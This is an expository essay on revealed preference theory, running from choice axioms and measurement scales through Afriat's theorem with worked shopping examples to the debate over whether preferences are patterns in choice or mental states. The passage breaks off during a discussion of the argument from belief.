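# Whether choices can establish preferences: consistency, measurement and the limits of revealed preference

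## Preferences, choices and measurement

Revealed preference is a method for working out what people want from what they choose. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes it as an approach that starts from observed choices rather than taking preferences or utility as given. If a person took A when she could have had B, the method infers that she prefers A to B, or at least likes A no less. Economists began to build theory on that inference in the 1930s. Judging whether a policy leaves people better off by their own standards requires finding out what they prefer, and their choices are often the only record.

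Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012) describes three lunches chosen at the same cafeteria, a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. A woman who made these choices might like all three equally, or like the burrito best but not want it two days running. She might also have wrongly believed that the pasta had no meat in it, chosen the sushi because the queue was shorter, or changed her mind about burritos. The notes also ask whether she made three choices from one menu or a single choice of a three-day plan. If the second reading is pushed far enough, a person makes only one choice in her life, of one very detailed plan, and an observer can infer almost nothing from it. Border declines to debate the question.

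So when does a record of choices establish that a person has a preference, and when does it establish which preference she has?

### From choices to a ranking

An option is anything a person could choose, described so that choosing one option rules out choosing another. A menu is the set of options available to her. A choice function C is a rule that gives, for every menu in some collection, the option or options she would choose from it. If she would take the burrito when the only alternative is pasta, then C({burrito, pasta}) = {burrito}. The definition allows ties, so C could return both dishes, but real records rarely show them. A till receipt lists what a shopper bought, but not what else she would have bought just as happily. Border notes that laboratory experiments can get around this by asking people to strike out the options they reject.

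The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which means that it belongs to someone and compares one thing with another. "I like motorcycling" does not express a preference, because it leaves out what the speaker likes it better than. Someone who strictly prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, while someone who is indifferent between them values the two equally.

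Such comparisons form a preference ordering, a ranking that allows ties, if they are also complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C, and the same holds for indifference.

Completeness sounds harmless until one looks for it. Offered a holiday in Cork or one in Ayr, Border reports, he might have no feeling that relates the two, which is not the same as feeling that they are equally good. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes a test that separates the two conditions. Add a small bonus to the Cork trip, say twenty euros. If the traveller was indifferent, the bonus should tip him towards Cork. If he still cannot rank the trips, they were incomparable for him all along. (The test assumes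 that the observer already knows he values the bonus.)

Some gaps of this kind would close in just one way if the person learned more or thought harder. Others could close in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which one. A few may never close. The encyclopedia's example of these is someone asked to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. There is already an ordering for an observer to discover only where a gap can close in just one way.

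Choice data are poor at showing any of this. If an experimenter requires an answer for every pair of options, the record will look complete whether or not the chooser's preferences are complete.

Transitivity is easier to test. The woman chooses between the three lunches two at a time. If she takes the burrito over the pasta, the pasta over the sushi, and the burrito over the sushi, her choices fit a single ranking, with the burrito on top and the sushi at the bottom. If she makes the same first two choices but takes the sushi over the burrito, her choices form a cycle. No ranking fits them, because some lunch would have to be on top, and she passed over the burrito for the sushi, the sushi for the pasta, and the pasta for the burrito.

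If she picks exactly one dish from each pair, there are eight possible patterns of choice. Six give a ranking and two are cycles. Someone who tossed a fair coin for each pair would therefore produce a ranking three times out of four, so a short run of consistent choices could easily be due to chance.

Even a careful person can have cyclic preferences, because some differences are too small to notice. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive. The encyclopedia also retells an example in which strict preference is cyclic. There are three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to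 box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem to her equally attractive. Within each colour, as with the coffee, she misses small differences. The red ball in box 3, for instance, must lie between the other two red balls in attractiveness, too close to either for her to tell them apart.

The best-known argument that people ought to avoid cyclic preferences is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B and B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however many swaps she has already made, which critics have questioned. At most, it shows that cyclic preferences can cost people money,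 not that people have them.

### The weak axiom

The standard test of consistency for menus of any finite size, including pairs, is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. For a person who picks one option from each menu, the axiom requires that if she chooses A when B is available, she never chooses B from a menu containing A. The woman violates this if she takes pasta from a menu of burrito, pasta and sushi, and then takes the burrito when the sushi has run out. Where ties are possible, the axiom requires instead that if she chooses A when B is available, then whenever she chooses B from a menu containing A, she chooses A as well.

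The cycle over three lunches does not violate the weak axiom if the observer sees only the three pairs, because each pair appears once and no choice directly reverses another. But any choice from all three dishes together would violate it, because she has already turned down each dish for one of the others. If she takes the burrito, for example, she takes it with the sushi available, although she earlier took the sushi over the burrito. This is the idea behind a theorem that Border states: if a person chooses something from every finite menu, her choices come from a complete and transitive ordering exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom. The proof needs only menus of two and three options.

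No one ever has such a record, as Border also says. Shoppers choose only from the budgets that prices and their incomes give them. With incomplete data, economists need a stronger condition that follows chains of choices (A over B, B over C, and so on) and rules out any that lead back to their starting point. Hendrik Houthakker proposed one in 1950, and in 1967 Afriat showed how to build a utility function from any finite set of purchases that passes a related test.

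Consistency in this sense is a weak requirement. Border imagines a man terrified of odd numbers who takes $2 when offered $1, $2 or $1,001. If the $2 is removed, he takes the $1,001. His choices fit a ranking, but most people would still think something was wrong with him.

Sensible people can also violate the axiom. A dinner guest who is offered the last apple or nothing politely takes nothing, but would have taken the apple had there been an orange as well. She chooses nothing over the apple in one case and the apple over nothing in the other, which is inconsistent. The natural reply is that "the last piece of fruit" and "an apple, with an orange left for someone else" are different options, so the inconsistency disappears once they are described that way. But an observer who may redescribe options whenever a choice looks inconsistent will never find an inconsistent choice, as with Border's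 single plan for a whole life. The axiom can be tested only after somebody has decided which options count as the same from one menu to the next, and that cannot be decided from the choices alone.

### What it takes to measure

Representational measurement is the theory of when one may attach numbers to an order, such as one derived from choices. Psychologists and other social scientists developed it from about 1950 onwards, partly in response to physicists and philosophers who had concluded that psychology could not measure anything.

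Weight is the easiest case. Two objects can be compared by placing them on an equal-arm balance and seeing which side sinks. Narens and Luce (1986) remark that people rarely order masses this way any more, but that the procedure still underlies the measurement of mass. Each weighing compares two objects without assigning a number to either. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the conditions the weighings must meet. The relation "at least as heavy as" must be transitive, and it must be complete, meaning that it holds between any two objects in one direction or both. Both conditions are claims about how the balance behaves, and they could turn out to be false.

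If they are true of a finite collection, we can number each object by counting how many objects in the collection it is at least as heavy as, including itself. Heavier objects then get higher numbers, and equally heavy objects get the same number. The same method works for lunches. If the woman ranks burrito above pasta above sushi, the dishes get 3, 2 and 1, and those numbers are a utility representation of her preferences. They represent her ranking, not amounts of pleasure, which is what older economists meant by utility. If her preferences formed a cycle, no such numbers could exist, because the burrito's number would have to be higher than the pasta's, the pasta's higher than the sushi's, and the sushi's higher than the burrito's.

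A complete and transitive ordering of infinitely many options may have no utility representation. The usual example is a person who compares options on two continuous quantities and looks at the second only to break ties in the first. A utility function would have to give each value of the first quantity its own interval of the number line, to leave room for ranking tied options by the second. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be an interval for every value.

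Two objects can be weighed together by putting them in the same pan of a balance. If the balance obeys some further axioms (among them that adding the same object to both sides never changes which side sinks), we can assign each object a number so that the combined weight is the sum of the individual weights, and only the unit is arbitrary. This is a ratio scale, which makes "twice as heavy" meaningful. Preferences have no obvious counterpart to this way of combining objects, and two burritos need not be worth twice as much as one.

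How much the numbers mean depends on how many other assignments would have worked equally well. Suppes and Zinnes classify scales this way in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963). On an ordinal scale, any numbers that keep the same order will do. Their example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank by seeing which one scratches which. The lunches could likewise be numbered 100, 2 and 1, so we can tell from the numbers that the woman ranks the burrito above the pasta, but not how far above.

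An interval scale is more demanding, because only the zero and the size of the unit can be changed, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are then meaningful, but ratios of the numbers themselves are not. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half as big as the step from 20 to 40. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 104, and the first step is still half the second. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50.

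To measure utility on an interval scale, theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have asked people to choose between gambles. Suppose the woman is indifferent between the pasta for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the burrito and a 30 per cent chance of the sushi. If the sushi has a utility of 0 and the burrito 1, the pasta has a utility of 0.7. In her choices under risk, the pasta therefore lies seven tenths of the way from the sushi to the burrito. Measuring utility this way requires her choices among gambles to satisfy further axioms, beyond completeness and transitivity.

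Many numbers in the human sciences lack any such justification. Suppes and Zinnes complain of tests and questionnaires whose readings correspond to no justified scale, though they concede that these instruments are so common in psychology that it may be too strong to call them useless. If a diner rates her pasta seven out of ten, whether the rating measures anything depends on whether some fact about her would make a different number wrong.

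Suppose a balance showed one stone heavier than a second, the second heavier than a third, and the third heavier than the first. People would suspect the balance and could check it against another. When a person's choices form a cycle like this, there is no comparable second instrument, and it is much less clear whether the choices are a faulty measure of the person's preferences or whether the person had no such preferences to measure.

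### Three claims under one name

"Revealed preference" names a research programme, a thesis about evidence and a thesis about what preferences are.

The programme began with Samuelson, who thought utility unmeasurable and wanted to rid economics of its "last vestiges". He planned to derive the laws of consumer demand from conditions on choices alone, and the plan succeeded with Houthakker's stronger axiom. But choices turned out to satisfy the axioms exactly when a person maximising a utility function would make them, so a project meant to abolish utility provided a way to construct it. Economists now fit utility functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from new menus.

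According to the thesis about evidence, economists should accept only choices as evidence about preferences. That excludes brain scans and psychological experiments on how people deliberate. It also excludes what people say they want, unless answering a question counts as behaviour.

The thesis about what preferences are goes further. It holds that saying someone prefers X to Y means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available, and that the word "prefers" refers to no inner state behind the choice. The thesis covers only economists' professional use of the word, so an economist who accepts it can still tell her friends that she prefers Bach to Brahms and mean something she feels.

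One can hold some of these claims without the others. Border teaches the whole programme and writes that the way to tell whether someone has a preference relation "must be by observing his or her choice behavior", which is close to the thesis about evidence. Yet he also treats preferences as mental relations and says that everyone he knows has felt one. In his reading, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer instead regard preferences as theoretical conveniences. If preferences were only patterns in choice, it would be natural to admit only choices as evidence. But admitting only choices as evidence does not imply that preferences are patterns in choice, since choices might be the only good evidence of something that is not itself a choice.

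There are four main views of what an observer finds when inferring a preference from choices. On the choice-based view, preferences, at least in economics, are just patterns in choice. On the mental-state view, they are states of mind that combine with beliefs to cause choices, so a choice only partly indicates a preference. On the constructed-preference view, people form many of their preferences only when they choose or answer a question. David Krantz, who helped build measurement theory, made a similar argument that there may be no complete ordering to measure. On the noisy-preference view, people do have a stable ordering but depart from it through error. Random utility models represent this error as a random term added to the value of each option.

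## The view that preference is a pattern in choice

On the choice-based view, an economist who writes that a shopper prefers apples to pears is describing only what the shopper would buy, not what goes on in her mind. Much of the view's appeal is mathematical. Between 1938 and 1967, economists found conditions on purchases that can fully replace utility in the theory of demand, and anyone can check those conditions against a list of prices and quantities.

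### Getting rid of utility

Samuelson opened his 1938 article with a short history of the assumptions that consumer theory had dropped. Economists had first given up the idea that the utility of one good is independent of how much a person has of the others, and then the idea that utility comes in measurable amounts. This left trade-off rates, such as how many pears would make up for losing a kilo of apples.

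Samuelson thought even this was too much. Economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, and he saw no better reason to trust introspection about trade-off rates. They assumed that a person grows more reluctant to give up pears as she runs short of them, and as far as he could see, they did so because it led to plausible demand curves.

He proposed instead, in words that Wong quotes, that the theory "could be founded on three postulates". Two of them are that prices and income determine what a person buys, and that she buys the same things if all prices and her income double. The third is the weak axiom. It follows that a shopper never buys more of a good because its price has gone up, provided she also gets enough extra money to afford her old purchases.

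When there are three or more goods, the weak axiom does not imply a symmetry that follows from utility maximisation. Suppose the price of apples rises by a cent, the shopper is compensated in that way, and she changes the amount of pears she buys. If she is maximising a utility function, a compensated one-cent rise in the price of pears must change her purchases of apples by the same amount. The philosopher Lukas Beck notes that Samuelson was unconcerned about this, writing in 1938 that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem".

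Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 by ruling out longer cycles. For example, a shopper might spend 10 euros each week on one kind of fruit. In the first week, apples cost 2 euros a kilo, pears 1 and plums 3, and she buys five kilos of apples, although the same weight of pears would have cost half as much. In the second week, apples cost 3, pears 2 and plums 1, and she buys five kilos of pears, although the same weight of plums would have cost half as much. In the third week, apples cost 1, pears 3 and plums 2, and she buys five kilos of plums, although the same weight of apples would have cost half as much.

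Each week five kilos of the remaining fruit would have cost 15 euros, so she has never directly reversed a choice. Her purchases therefore satisfy the weak axiom, but they form a circle in which she chooses apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Houthakker's strong axiom forbids circles of any length. Adding it yields the missing symmetry, and the conditions on choice then imply everything about demand that a utility function would.

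Scholars disagree about how far Samuelson wanted to banish utility. According to Beck, by 1950 Samuelson was saying that he had always wanted a theory with the same implications as ordinal utility but a firmer footing in observation. *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his years at Harvard, argues that he became an advocate of ordinal utility as early as mid-1938. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson drew a comparison with physics. A physicist can predict the motion of Galileo's ball more easily by saying that it rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain integral, without supposing that the ball is trying to do so. On the choice-based view, a utility function likewise describes a shopper's choices without supposing that the shopper is trying to maximise it.

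### What Afriat proved

Houthakker's result concerns what a shopper would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Real records are short lists of purchases, and Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to those. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah give a compact proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024).

On shopping trip number t, the shopper faces prices pₜ (one for each good) and buys the bundle xₜ (one quantity for each good). At those prices, the bundle from another trip s would have cost pₜ·xₛ, the sum of each quantity times its price.

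We write xₜ R xₛ if xₛ would have cost no more than xₜ on trip t. She could have had xₛ, so she must consider xₜ at least as good. We write xₜ P xₛ if xₛ would have cost strictly less. She could then have had xₛ and a little more, so she must consider xₜ better.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out any chain of purchases x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ that closes with xₖ P x₁. It is slightly more lenient than Houthakker's axiom because it allows a consumer to like two bundles equally, rather than counting every other bundle she could have afforded as strictly worse.

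The assumption that the shopper would always have a use for "a little more besides" matters because, without some assumption of this kind, every possible list of purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles, and no record could count against the theory. The theorem assumes only that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that she likes better.

Given that assumption, Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it. A function fits if it assigns each purchase at least as high a number as anything else she could have afforded on that trip. Well-behaved means continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Concavity implies that a half-and-half mix of two bundles gets a number at least as high as the average of their two numbers.

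That a utility maximiser obeys the axiom is easy to see. Utility never rises along a chain x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ, so xₖ has no more of it than x₁, whereas xₖ P x₁ would require xₖ to have more. The converse is harder, and goes through what economists call Afriat's inequalities. For each trip t we look for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

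*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) repeats the economist Hal Varian's interpretation of these numbers, in which uₜ measures the utility the shopper got from trip t and λₜ measures what an extra euro would have been worth to her at the time. The last term contains the difference in cost between the two bundles at the prices of trip t. So if xₛ would have cost 3 euros more than xₜ, it can be better by at most 3λₜ, and if it would have cost 3 euros less, it must be worse by at least 3λₜ.

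Whenever the purchases satisfy the axiom, Dziewulski and colleagues show how to calculate suitable numbers step by step, starting with the purchases that no other purchase beats. A computer can also find them quickly by linear programming. The utility function is then

U(x) = the smallest value, over all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each trip sets an upper limit on a bundle's utility, and U assigns the bundle the lowest of these limits. Any bundle the shopper could have afforded on trip t cost no more than xₜ, so its limit from that trip is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) is exactly uₜ, so no bundle within her budget has a higher utility than the one she bought.

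According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), assuming a concave utility function has the same empirical content as the much weaker assumption about nearby bundles. This is convenient for theorists, but it also means that we can never tell from purchases of this kind whether a shopper's utility is concave.

The theorem needs goods that people can buy in any quantity. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example equivalent to this one. An apple costs 3 euros and an orange 2, and a shopper with 3 euros buys the apple. The next day the prices swap and she buys the orange. Each time the other fruit is cheaper, so she violates the axiom. But if she likes the two equally, can buy only whole fruit and has no use for a leftover euro, she has done as well as she could. Polisson and Quah showed in 2013 that this explanation fails if she can spend leftover money on at least one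 good sold in any amount, even one the economist does not observe.

### Two shopping records

With only two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough, because the weak and generalized axioms then coincide. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have 10 euros a week for apples and pears. Each bracket in the table gives kilos of apples, then kilos of pears.

| Shopper | Bought | Prices | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
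|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, week 1 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Ruth, week 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | 10 | 8 |
| Omar, week 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 10 | 11 |
| Omar, week 2 | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | 10 | 11 |

Ruth's choices are inconsistent. In each week she could have bought the other week's bundle for 2 euros less than she spent. Afriat's inequalities for her are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂, so each bundle would have to score lower than the other, which is impossible.

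Her conflict is fairly mild. In 1973 Afriat proposed a way to measure how mild such a conflict is. For a number e between 0 and 1, a bundle counts as available on a trip only if it would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The efficiency index is the highest e at which her purchases no longer contradict one another. At 0.9, Ruth has a notional 9 euros and the rejected bundles cost only 8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, she has exactly the 8 euros that each rejected bundle costs, so the two bundles count as equally good. The axiom allows that, so her index is 0.8.

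The number can be read as a measure of waste. Suppose Ruth values a bundle by multiplying the kilos of apples by the kilos of pears, so that both her bundles score 8. In the first week she could have spent her 10 euros on five kilos of apples and two and a half of pears, for a score of 12.5, or reached a score of 8 for only 8 euros. The second week is the same with the fruits reversed, so she wasted a fifth of her money each time. Other utility functions can give different amounts of waste, but on every increasing one she wasted at least a fifth of her money in at least one of the two weeks.

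That holds only if one utility function applies to both weeks. Ruth may have stopped liking pears in between, or had guests who liked them. Experimenters use the index to score how consistent people are, but waste and a change of taste can produce the same score.

Omar's choices do not conflict. In each week he could not afford the bundle he bought in the other, so he never turned either bundle down, and his efficiency index is 1. His choices therefore do not show which bundle he prefers.

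The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂. If we set both λs to 1, the two utilities may differ by up to 1. If u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0, Afriat's recipe assigns the smaller of a + 2b − 9 and 2a + b − 10 to a bundle of a kilos of apples and b kilos of pears. The first week's bundle (4, 3) scores 1 and the second week's (3, 4) scores 0. If u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, the recipe gives the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 9, so (4, 3) scores 0 and (3, 4) scores 1. Both functions fully explain both purchases, as does one with u₁ = u₂, which makes the buyer indifferent between the two bundles.

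*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses Afriat's theorem to infer what a system is trying to achieve from its behavior, and notes that the recovered utilities are only ordinal. The ambiguity in Omar's case goes further, because the two functions above give different rankings.

*Revealed Price Preference* (2018) gives the general rule behind the example. If the data do not rank purchase A at least as high as purchase B, either directly or through a chain of comparisons, then some ordering that fits all the data ranks B strictly above A. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), which applies the theorem to radar systems, accordingly treats the answer as a set of utility functions.

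Omar's purchases are consistent, so a preference ordering could have produced them. Their consistency does not show which ordering did, or even that any did, since a man who filled his basket at random might have bought the same fruit.

More data would help. If both fruits cost 1 euro a kilo and Omar had 7 euros, he could afford either bundle. If he then chose (4, 3), every utility function that fits his choices would have to rank it at least as high as (3, 4). Economists usually cannot set prices, though, and critics have long complained that predictions remain imprecise even when choices pass the test. In a lecture published by the IFS, a British research institute, the economist Richard Blundell replied that newer methods give tight bounds on how demand responds to prices and on what price and tax changes cost consumers. An economist studying a tax has little need to know which of the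 remaining orderings is Omar's if they all give much the same answer.

### Economics without minds

If the same purchases fit opposite rankings, economists could ask Omar which bundle he likes better. Defenders of the choice-based view need a reason to deny that his answer would settle what he prefers and that his purchases are only evidence of it.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine treating a chooser as a robot that takes in menus and puts out choices. Calling its choices consistent, in the sense that they fit an ordering, then means only that they do not depend on how the task is set up. A robot that takes A from A, B and C, but B from A and B, is inconsistent. If it first decides whether to take C, and chooses between A and B only after turning C down, it ends up with B instead of A.

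Rubinstein and Salant think that economists cannot do without mental preferences. They give the extreme example of a person who has a clear idea of what makes her happy but, because of a mental fault, reliably chooses whatever makes her least happy. Her choices fit an ordering perfectly, but it is the reverse of her real one. That ordering would mislead an economist about what is good for her, though it is the right one to use for predicting her shopping.

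Gul and Pesendorfer built a programme on that second purpose. *The Case for Mindless Economics* opposes two claims of neuroeconomics, the field that brings brain science and psychology into economics. One is that physiological and psychological evidence can support or refute economic models. The other is that welfare should be judged by what makes people happy instead of by the utilities that govern their choices.

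Their main argument against the first claim is a dilemma, which the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes. If a new theory is based on something other than choices, either it makes new predictions about behaviour, which economists can test against choices, or it makes none and the change is vacuous. They add that only a person's choices, not a medical examination, can reveal how averse to risk she is.

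Gul and Pesendorfer also imagine that drug addicts' purchases satisfy the strong axiom. They think it would be absurd to conclude from this that addicts have no limbic system, since brain science doesn't involve the axiom, and equally absurd to refute an economic theory with evidence about the brain. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* on his blog Bet On It, agrees with them about neuroscience but not about psychology. He argues that economics and psychology both deal with mental states, such as how likely a person thinks something is. His objection will not persuade anyone who already holds that the preferences in economic models are patterns in choice.

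A more serious weakness of the dilemma is that it shows that choices can test any theory about choices, but not that nothing else can. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, illustrates this with an imaginary year-long experiment on Coke and Pepsi. Researchers repeatedly offer Conor two bundles of cans and find that he always takes the one with the higher value of ⅔ ln(x) + ⅓ ln(y), where x is the number of Cokes, y the number of Pepsis and ln the natural logarithm. He would therefore take nine Cokes and one Pepsi over four of each. Helen, whose weights are ½ and ½, would take four of each.

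Coke's chief economist would like to know these weights for a thousand people, but a thousand such experiments would cost too much. Suppose the researchers notice that the electrical response of a person's skin while she drinks a Coke predicts her weights very well. The economist can then measure skin instead. Her model is still about nothing but choices, and evidence from skin now bears on it. (Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that somebody first had to check the skin readings against choices. That makes choices the final test, which is less than they claimed.)

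Clarke nonetheless defends the choice-based view. He drops the restriction on evidence but keeps a restriction on content. If a psychologist tells the Coke researchers that people rarely choose what they most desire, the researchers can reply that the formula describes choices, so findings about desires do not contradict it.

Clarke illustrates what economists mean by preference with Eve, who would take lobster from any menu that offers it, steak if there is no lobster, and salad if there is neither. When an economist writes that Eve likes lobster at least as much as steak, Clarke reads this as shorthand for a claim about her choices rather than a description of her mind. It means that in some circumstance Eve would choose a guaranteed lobster when she could have had a guaranteed steak. Similarly, a blue line on a map may mean that a motorway joins London and Bristol, but nobody infers that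 motorways are blue lines. Clarke can therefore agree that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns in choice.

The circumstances include some that never arise, so the view can account for Omar, who has never been able to choose between his two bundles. If there is a fact about which bundle he would take, that fact is his preference, and two weeks of shopping are too little to reveal it.

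Hypothetical choices raise a further problem, because Eve might well choose steak if her tastes changed. Clarke therefore excludes circumstances that are too far-fetched by counting only those in which her everyday preferences are the same as they actually are. He admits that, as a result, his definition does not reduce preference to something else. Preferences in the economist's sense may be patterns in choice, but everyday preferences are needed to determine which choices belong to the pattern.

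One reason to use the shorthand is that a model may predict choices well even when it misdescribes the consumer's mind. Clarke gives the example of a consumer called Adam. His tastes shift with his mood, but a standard model treats them as fixed. He compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and takes no pleasure in, and the model represents this as a liking for kitchenware. It also misrepresents his attitude to enormous bundles he will never be able to afford, such as a thousand loaves of bread. The model may still predict his monthly shopping quite well, because the fixed tastes may be a good average of his shifting ones, and the invented liking makes up for the model's omission of his compulsion.

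An economist should accept this model for predicting how a tax will change what Adam buys, but reject it for understanding Adam. Clarke draws an analogy with a climate model that predicts the seasons in the tropics well but compares regions badly. Scientists can rely on its predictions about the seasons without believing what it implies about differences between regions. Describing how prices, incomes and taxes affect choices is one of the central aims of economics, so he concludes that economists may read their models as descriptions of choice when they pursue that aim. His defence does not extend to judgements about welfare, and he leaves aside the objection that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs.

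Treating preferences as shorthand for patterns in choice does not make the models true. If people's choices violate the weak axiom, no ordering fits them, however preference is interpreted, but the choices may follow a different pattern. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first eliminates every resort for which another has more stars and a lower price, and then chooses among the rest by some complicated rule. Her choices may violate the weak axiom, but they must satisfy a testable condition, and an observer who sees enough of them can reconstruct both stages.

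Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, gives three advantages of putting psychology in a black box. Economists keep a clear boundary between their subject and psychology or neuroscience, they avoid basing their models on particular mental processes that they have reason to doubt, and their theory becomes more general because it applies whatever process leads to the choice. The radar research is an extreme case, since Afriat's test works the same way on a radar as on a shopper. Thoma concedes to critics that economists need some facts about a person's mind to describe that person's options properly, but she still treats the person's preferences among those options as behavioural.

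In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma argues that the orderings in economic models are poor candidates for mental states. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to keep calm. To fit both days into one ordering, the economist must distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and keep splitting options until the descriptions cover everything that could affect her choice. Ordinary desires are much coarser, so on the quiet morning she may like coffee without having any view about drinks and meetings. Thoma concludes that if people seldom have attitudes as detailed as the theory requires, economists do better to read its preferences as patterns in choice.

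Beck replies that functionalism has all three of the advantages she lists. Functionalism holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, linking what happens to a person, their other mental states and what they do. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) defends the view that preferences are as real as electrons, and Beck draws on its functionalist version of that view. A functionalist does not have to say what a preference is made of or how it works inside. Economics need not become neuroscience, economists need not back any one theory of how people decide, and quite different processes can fill the same role. Beck also points out that functional states need not be conscious, so the woman might be disposed to switch to tea before meetings without having thought about it.

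The choice-based view avoids having to infer that something in a person produces her choices, an inference that can be wrong. Adam's regular shopping might come from a dozen unrelated habits rather than anything like a single ranking, and a description of his purchases would still be accurate. Beck accepts that avoiding this inference makes it safer to attribute preferences to people, but doubts that this is worth much if economists also want preferences to explain why people choose as they do.

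## The view that preference is a state of mind

Preferences can explain people's choices only if they are something other than those choices, and on the mental-state view they are. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists already work with preferences of this kind and that Gul and Pesendorfer have misdescribed what economists do. He is not asking economists to change their practice.

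### Evaluations and roles

Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. An evaluation, as he uses the word, is a ranking that influences what a person does. It is comparative because it compares one option with another, which a wish need not do. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them, even if she is mistaken about them. It is total because it reflects everything that affects her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

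Hausman's use of "preference" to mean a total evaluation departs from everyday speech. Suppose Jill visits her uncle on Sunday although she would enjoy the cinema more. A friend might say that she preferred the cinema but visited her uncle out of duty. For Hausman, a ranking by enjoyment is only a partial evaluation, and so is a ranking by what would do her uncle good. Jill's sense of duty is one of the things that moved her, so in his sense she preferred the visit. A total evaluation need not be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

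Hausman doubts that anyone has a complete and transitive ranking of everything they might choose. Economists assume such a ranking as an idealisation. He thinks this is reasonable when there are few options, as when a buyer has narrowed her search to three or four cars.

People must also have preferences among outcomes they cannot choose. In a game of two moves, the first player decides which outcomes the second can pick from. To play well, she must rank outcomes that only her opponent can bring about. No single voter chooses who wins an election, yet voters' preferences among the possible winners explain how they vote. If preferences were nothing but choices, neither the player nor the voters would have preferences among these outcomes, so such preferences could not explain what they do.

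A defender of the choice-based view can answer that a voter prefers one candidate if she would choose him were the decision hers alone. Hausman replies that this is a prediction, not an actual choice. The prediction assumes that the voter is already disposed to choose that candidate if she comes to believe the decision is hers. He counts a disposition that depends on her beliefs as a mental preference.

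Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion by comparing economics with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories could not be true without them. Nearly every economic theory of individual choice includes something that motivates action, as preferences do, and many include something that represents how things are, as beliefs do. If economics is a normal science, economists should accept for now that these correspond to something real. If something plays one of these roles for a person, that is at least a good sign that it is a mental state, and functionalists hold that playing such a role is all it takes to be one.

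They add that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived.

The comparison with electrons would not persuade Clarke, who reads a utility function as shorthand for choices and so would deny that the theory needs any mental state to be true. Dietrich and List regard this as accepting a successful theory while rejecting some of the things it implies exist. But Clarke disagrees with them about whether the theory implies mental states at all, and their argument works only for someone who already reads economic models as describing more than choice.

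The two versions of the mental-state view differ in scope. Functionalists can attribute preferences to a committee, a pigeon or a robot if something in it plays the right role. Hausman has conceded that his account covers only human preferences and is therefore less general.

### What Sam thought she was eating

In an example of Thoma's that Beck retells, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that she likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what she does tomorrow. Critics of the choice-based view call this the argument from belief. People act on preferences and beliefs together, so an observer cannot infer the preference from the act without knowing the belief.

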